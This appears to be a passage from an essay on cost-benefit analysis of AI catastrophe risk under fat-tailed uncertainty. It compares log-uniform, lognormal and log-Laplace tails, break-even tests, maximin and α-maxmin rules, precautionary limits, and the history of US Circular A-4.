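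If people knew the risk was exactly 6.9%, they would learn nothing by waiting and should build immediately. The value of waiting comes from the small chance that the risk is far above the threshold, so an analyst who cuts off the upper tail of the risk estimates will undervalue delay.

Bostrom tests this idea in a more detailed model. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and each safety test fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people don't wait as long to launch systems that turn out to be fairly safe. The average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are better off overall.

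Delay also does irreversible harm, because people who die during a pause can't benefit from later medicine. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban or push development into secret military programs. In the example above, waiting five years to learn the true risk is better than building now unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about one in three. With the less accurate test, that threshold falls to about 8%.

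The best time to pause is also uncertain. Bostrom's model puts all the danger at launch, which favors building a finished system quickly and pausing then. Gan also counts danger during development. Building more capable systems first can make safety research more productive, but the developer then faces the hazards of development without the protection that research would have given. An early pause reduces those hazards, but the developer may have more computing power when work resumes, and so may follow a different path than it would have without the pause.

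## Testing whether the recommendation survives another tail

A finished analysis recommends something, such as a budget, a launch date or a verdict on one program, and the recommendation may depend on the tail the analyst chose. In the climate dispute, economists have mostly argued about which tail the evidence supports. Dethier thinks they would make more progress by comparing the policies that follow from each. An analyst can make the same comparison for AI in five steps:

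1. Refit the elicited range with a thin, a heavy and a fat tail, and calculate the expected loss under each.
2. Repeat the calculation with the cap ten times lower and ten times higher.
3. Report the share of the expected loss that comes from beyond the elicited range.
4. Find the break-even point, which is the expected loss at which the policy is just worth its cost.
5. List the tails that put the expected loss above that point and those that put it below.

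Regulators already use break-even points for other purposes. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents them as a way to combine costs that analysts can measure with benefits they can't. An analyst with no estimate of a benefit can still work out how large it would have to be to match the costs, then ask whether anyone believes it is that large.

### The check applied to the disaster example

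The expert in the earlier disaster example gave a range of 1,000 to 10 million deaths. The log-uniform fitted to it gave 1.6 million expected deaths, the lognormal 4.7 million and the log-Laplace 28 million. Suppose a safety program would avert 1% of the expected deaths and cost $300 billion. At $10 million a life,

break-even point = $300 billion / (1% × $10 million) = 3 million expected deaths.

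The program's benefit is about $160 billion under the log-uniform distribution, $470 billion under the lognormal and $2.8 trillion under the log-Laplace. So it fails the test under the first distribution and passes under the other two. The next table shows the results at other prices.

| Cost of the program | Break-even point | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 million deaths | Pass | Pass | Pass |
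| $300 billion | 3 million | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| $1 trillion | 10 million | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| $3 trillion | 30 million | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Among these three curves, the choice matters only if the program costs between about $160 billion and $2.8 trillion.

Moving the cap changes the expected deaths as follows.

| Cap on deaths | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
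| 800 million | 1.6 million | 3.9 million | 8.9 million |
| 8 billion | 1.6 million | 4.7 million | 28 million |
| 80 billion | 1.6 million | 5.0 million | 89 million |

At $300 billion, the lower cap moves no curve across the break-even point. At $1 trillion, it moves the log-Laplace below that point, so the program passes only if the analyst accepts both the fat tail and the possibility that a disaster kills more than a tenth of humanity.

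The highest cap makes sense only if the analyst counts future people. In that case, extinction should count as 80 billion lives lost as soon as the last of today's 8 billion people dies. The expected loss is then 6.7 million lives under the lognormal and 156 million under the log-Laplace, both larger than the losses from extending the curve to 80 billion.

Losses above the expert's 95th percentile account for 40% to 98% of the expected deaths, depending on the curve. The smaller losses add up to less than a million expected deaths under every curve, and if only those counted, the program would be worth $47 billion to $98 billion. The case for paying $300 billion therefore depends on disasters larger than any the expert described.

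An expert who has no opinion about lognormals may well have one about how many people the worst 5% of disasters would kill on average, so the break-even point can be put to them in those terms. For the $300 billion program to be worth its cost, that 5% tail has to supply the 2 to 2.5 million expected deaths that the rest of the curve doesn't, which means an average of at least 40 to 50 million deaths per disaster in the tail. For the $1 trillion program, the average has to be at least 180 to 190 million.

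For the other curves fitted earlier to the same answers, the recommendation at $300 billion depends on how far the curve extends. The program is worth funding under every curve that continues to the cap, but not under any that ends by 25 million deaths.

All of these results assume that the disaster will happen. If it has only a 10% chance of happening, the break-even point for the $300 billion program rises to 30 million deaths per disaster, and the program isn't worth its cost under any of the three main curves. The results also assume that the program works equally well on disasters of every size. A program that prevented 1% of the deaths in disasters that kill up to 10 million people, but none in larger ones, would be worth at most $98 billion. It would be worth the most under the log-uniform curve, which puts the most expected deaths inside the elicited range.

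### Averaging over the candidate tails

If several tails are defensible, the analyst can give each a probability and average the results. With equal weights, the three curves give 11.5 million expected deaths. The $1 trillion program passes, even though it fails under two of the three curves, because the log-Laplace supplies 82% of the average. It would pass with any weight above 27% on the log-Laplace if the other two curves shared the rest equally. If the average included only the log-uniform and the log-Laplace, the $300 billion program would pass with a little over 5% on the log-Laplace.

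Averaging is the right method for an expected-value calculation, provided the weights match what the analyst believes. Equal weights usually don't, because they depend on which curves happened to be on the list, and anyone can add another. If a colleague adds the log-Cauchy, which gives 180 million expected deaths, and weights it at only 5%, the average rises from 11.5 million to 20 million. Data won't correct a badly chosen weight in time, because it would take around 40 disasters to tell even the lognormal from the log-Laplace.

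### Maximin and other rules for unknown odds

Some writers think analysts should stop assigning probabilities when they know this little. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls this situation deep uncertainty, gives runaway AI as an example, and surveys decision rules that need fewer probabilities or none.

Many of these rules start from an experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds both colors in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on blue. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices, because if the chance of drawing red is below half, the chance of drawing blue must be above half. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Farber thinks it can be reasonable outside the laboratory, where complete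 disagreement between two models is a sign that nobody understands the process. The actual outcome might also be one that neither model includes.

The simplest ambiguity-averse rule is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Lashkari suggested it for the safety budget. With the three tails, maximin depends only on the log-Laplace and would allow spending up to $2.8 trillion on the program. Adding the log-Cauchy raises the limit to $18 trillion, more than half of US GDP. The budget therefore depends on the most alarming tail anyone proposes, even if no one has shown that it is likely.

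Maximin applied to outcomes instead of tails gives no reason to buy the program at any price. The worst outcome is that everyone dies, and a program that averts 1% of expected deaths leaves that outcome possible. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, Institute for Law & AI, 2022) makes the same objection about pandemics. No available policy rules out the worst pandemic, so maximin can't choose between the policies.

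Maximin may be too strict when a policy can rule out the worst case. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin would rule out the drug. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* calls maximin tempting but also warns against it where removing the worst case would be very costly, create uncertain risks of its own or give up possible "miracles". A long pause in AI development could have all three effects.

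A gentler rule, known as α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. In the example, the analyst would use

expected deaths = α × 28 million + (1 − α) × 1.6 million,

where α is the weight on the worst tail. The $300 billion program passes if α is above about 5%, and the $1 trillion program if it is above about 31%. Farber describes α as a balance between hopes and fears. The rule suits AI better than maximin does, because it also counts the loss of a very good future. But nobody has shown what α should be, and the lognormal, which lies between the extremes, has no influence at all. Adding the log-Cauchy lowers the threshold for the $1 trillion program from 31% to about 5%.

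Farber also describes a rule by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji that uses every candidate tail. The analyst gives each tail a probability, calculates the expected result under it, and penalizes bad results more than proportionally. Suppose the three tails are equally likely and the penalty grows with the square of the expected loss. The most the program is worth then rises from about $1.2 trillion under plain averaging to about $2.4 trillion. Farber objects that the rule needs a probability for every tail, which people may not be able to give when they don't know which distributions are possible.

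Like Karger, Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty for practical decisions because a government that refuses to estimate a risk still acts on an implicit estimate. The essay quotes a reply to this kind of argument from the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that people should then improve their estimates, since rules of thumb such as maximin suffer from the same biases. That answer does not help one choose between the lognormal and the log-Laplace.

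Disliking unknown odds doesn't necessarily lead to more safety spending either. Someone worried about how many people will die looks at the log-Laplace, while a funder worried about wasting money looks at the log-uniform, under which $300 billion buys only about $160 billion of benefit. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces a series on choosing between charitable causes, separates these attitudes. People who most want to avoid terrible outcomes have more reason to fund work on existential risk. People who most want their own money to make a difference have less, and so do people who avoid actions whose value depends on probabilities they can't pin down. A funder who claims to be cautious should say which of these attitudes they mean.

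### A precautionary limit on risk

A government could instead set a maximum acceptable risk. Farber reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed several versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to consider very unlikely disasters. A stricter one adds a margin of safety that depends on its cost, and under the strictest, regulators try to eliminate the worst case.

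Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a disaster, if it happens, kills more than a billion people. The chance is zero under the log-uniform and 1 in 2,000 under the lognormal, so both meet the limit. Under the log-Laplace it is 1 in 200, five times the limit, so the decision still depends on the tail. A limit of this kind does have advantages over an expected value, because it needs no price for a life and raising the cap above 8 billion doesn't affect it.

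The limit also doesn't account for the cost of safety or how much safety money can buy. If the log-Laplace is right, a program has to remove 80% of the risk of a billion deaths to meet the limit. The limit would reject a free program that removes 79% but accept one that removes 80% at any price. A mandatory limit could therefore rule out AI systems whose benefits far exceed their expected harm.

Phillips-Robins adds that nobody can set a sensible limit without the estimates of probability and loss that the limit was supposed to replace. A 0.01% chance of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not be, because the pathogen could kill far more people. Once an agency has made the estimates needed to set both limits, it could use those estimates to compare costs and benefits directly.

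### Written reasons beside the numbers

Phillips-Robins would keep the cost-benefit calculation but require officials to give written reasons alongside it whenever the result depends on a tiny, very uncertain chance of an enormous loss. Having to give reasons may lead officials to consult more experts, and it gives Congress and the public something specific to criticize.

In the disaster example, the written case should explain how a large disaster becomes a much larger one. Once a disaster has killed 10 million people, the chance that it goes on to kill more than a billion is zero under the log-uniform, 1% under the lognormal and 10% under the log-Laplace. An analyst who uses the log-Laplace should explain why people would so often fail to stop the disaster in time, and one who uses the log-uniform should explain what would always stop it before it killed more than a billion.

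The essay also offers a statistical reason to distrust very large claims. Suppose that the effects of similar programs follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, and that the error in a new estimate is typically as large as the estimate. By Bayes' rule, a program claimed to save 1,000 lives then has an expected benefit of 500 lives. For larger claims the expected benefit falls, to 99 lives for a claim of 10,000 and to 1 for a claim of a million.

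That result depends on a thin tail. If the effects of similar programs follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1,000 lives, the corrected estimate levels off at about 950 lives however large the claim is. If the tail exponent is below 1, the estimate keeps rising with the claim. An analyst who uses this argument to dismiss a fat-tailed estimate has therefore already assumed that such programs rarely have extreme effects.

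Written reasons can mislead too, because a vivid story can persuade people without being probable. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes pairing detailed catastrophe scenarios with underwriting, the process insurers use to quantify a risk. Its model supports keeping the two tasks independent, so that the people estimating the risk aren't defending their own story. It also supports using scenarios that describe causes and possible remedies in detail. The paper acknowledges that deep ambiguity will remain, and a reader of two well-argued cases for different tails would still have to choose between them.

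### US guidance on catastrophic risk

US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, following guidance from the Office of Management and Budget called Circular A-4. In 2022, when the Biden administration was planning to revise the circular, Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment that would have directed agencies to estimate costs and benefits in numbers even for catastrophic and existential risks, consider fat tails, and supplement the numbers with a written case. Under separate, nonbinding principles, agencies were not to ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. A proposed executive order would also have required them to report on such risks every year.

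The essay illustrates fat tails with share prices. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, against around 16% under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. On threats to human survival, Phillips-Robins shares Weitzman's worry that the result depends on an arbitrary limit on the loss, and therefore treats the final numbers as a sign of the direction policy should take, not as definitive answers. That is sensible for the $100 billion program, which is recommended under every tail, but for the $300 billion program even the direction depends on which tail is assumed.

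The circular in force at the time, from 2003, introduced formal probability analysis for rules with an economic impact of more than a billion dollars, according to OMB. An agency that does this analysis for an AI rule has to choose a tail. Where the science is too uncertain for probabilities, the circular lets agencies present separate scenarios instead, but Farber complains that it gives no guidance on how to construct them or use the results.

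In April 2023, OMB published a draft revision with a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote but wanted the circular to state clearly that even very unlikely catastrophes count. They also objected that the draft's advice on choosing between models was largely confined to another footnote, which told agencies to try several. An agency could have followed that advice by fitting all three tails and still not known how to choose between them.

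The final revision of Circular A-4 replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, according to an official OMB notice. OMB rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version on February 12, 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to June 24, 2026. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also returned the companion guidance for federal programs to its 1992 version.

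Agencies must still weigh costs and benefits, though the requirement is disputed. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a November 2026 argument for exempting tax and benefit rules from it. But the guidance that agencies now follow contains neither Phillips-Robins's amendment nor the draft's footnote on catastrophic risk.

Agencies following the 2003 circular also discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year, which can change the tail test's result. If the $300 billion program averted deaths ten years from now, its break-even point would be 4.0 million expected deaths at 3% and 5.9 million at 7%. The lognormal gives 4.7 million expected deaths, so the program passes at 3% but fails at 7%.

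Winter and colleagues would consider a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. The usual argument for discounting is that people can invest a resource today and have more of it later, but they can't do this with something they have lost for good. Dethier argues that the ethical reasons for choosing a discount rate also bear on the choice of tail. An agency that uses a low rate to protect future people should therefore ask whether the same concern is a reason to include the worst outcomes in its calculation.
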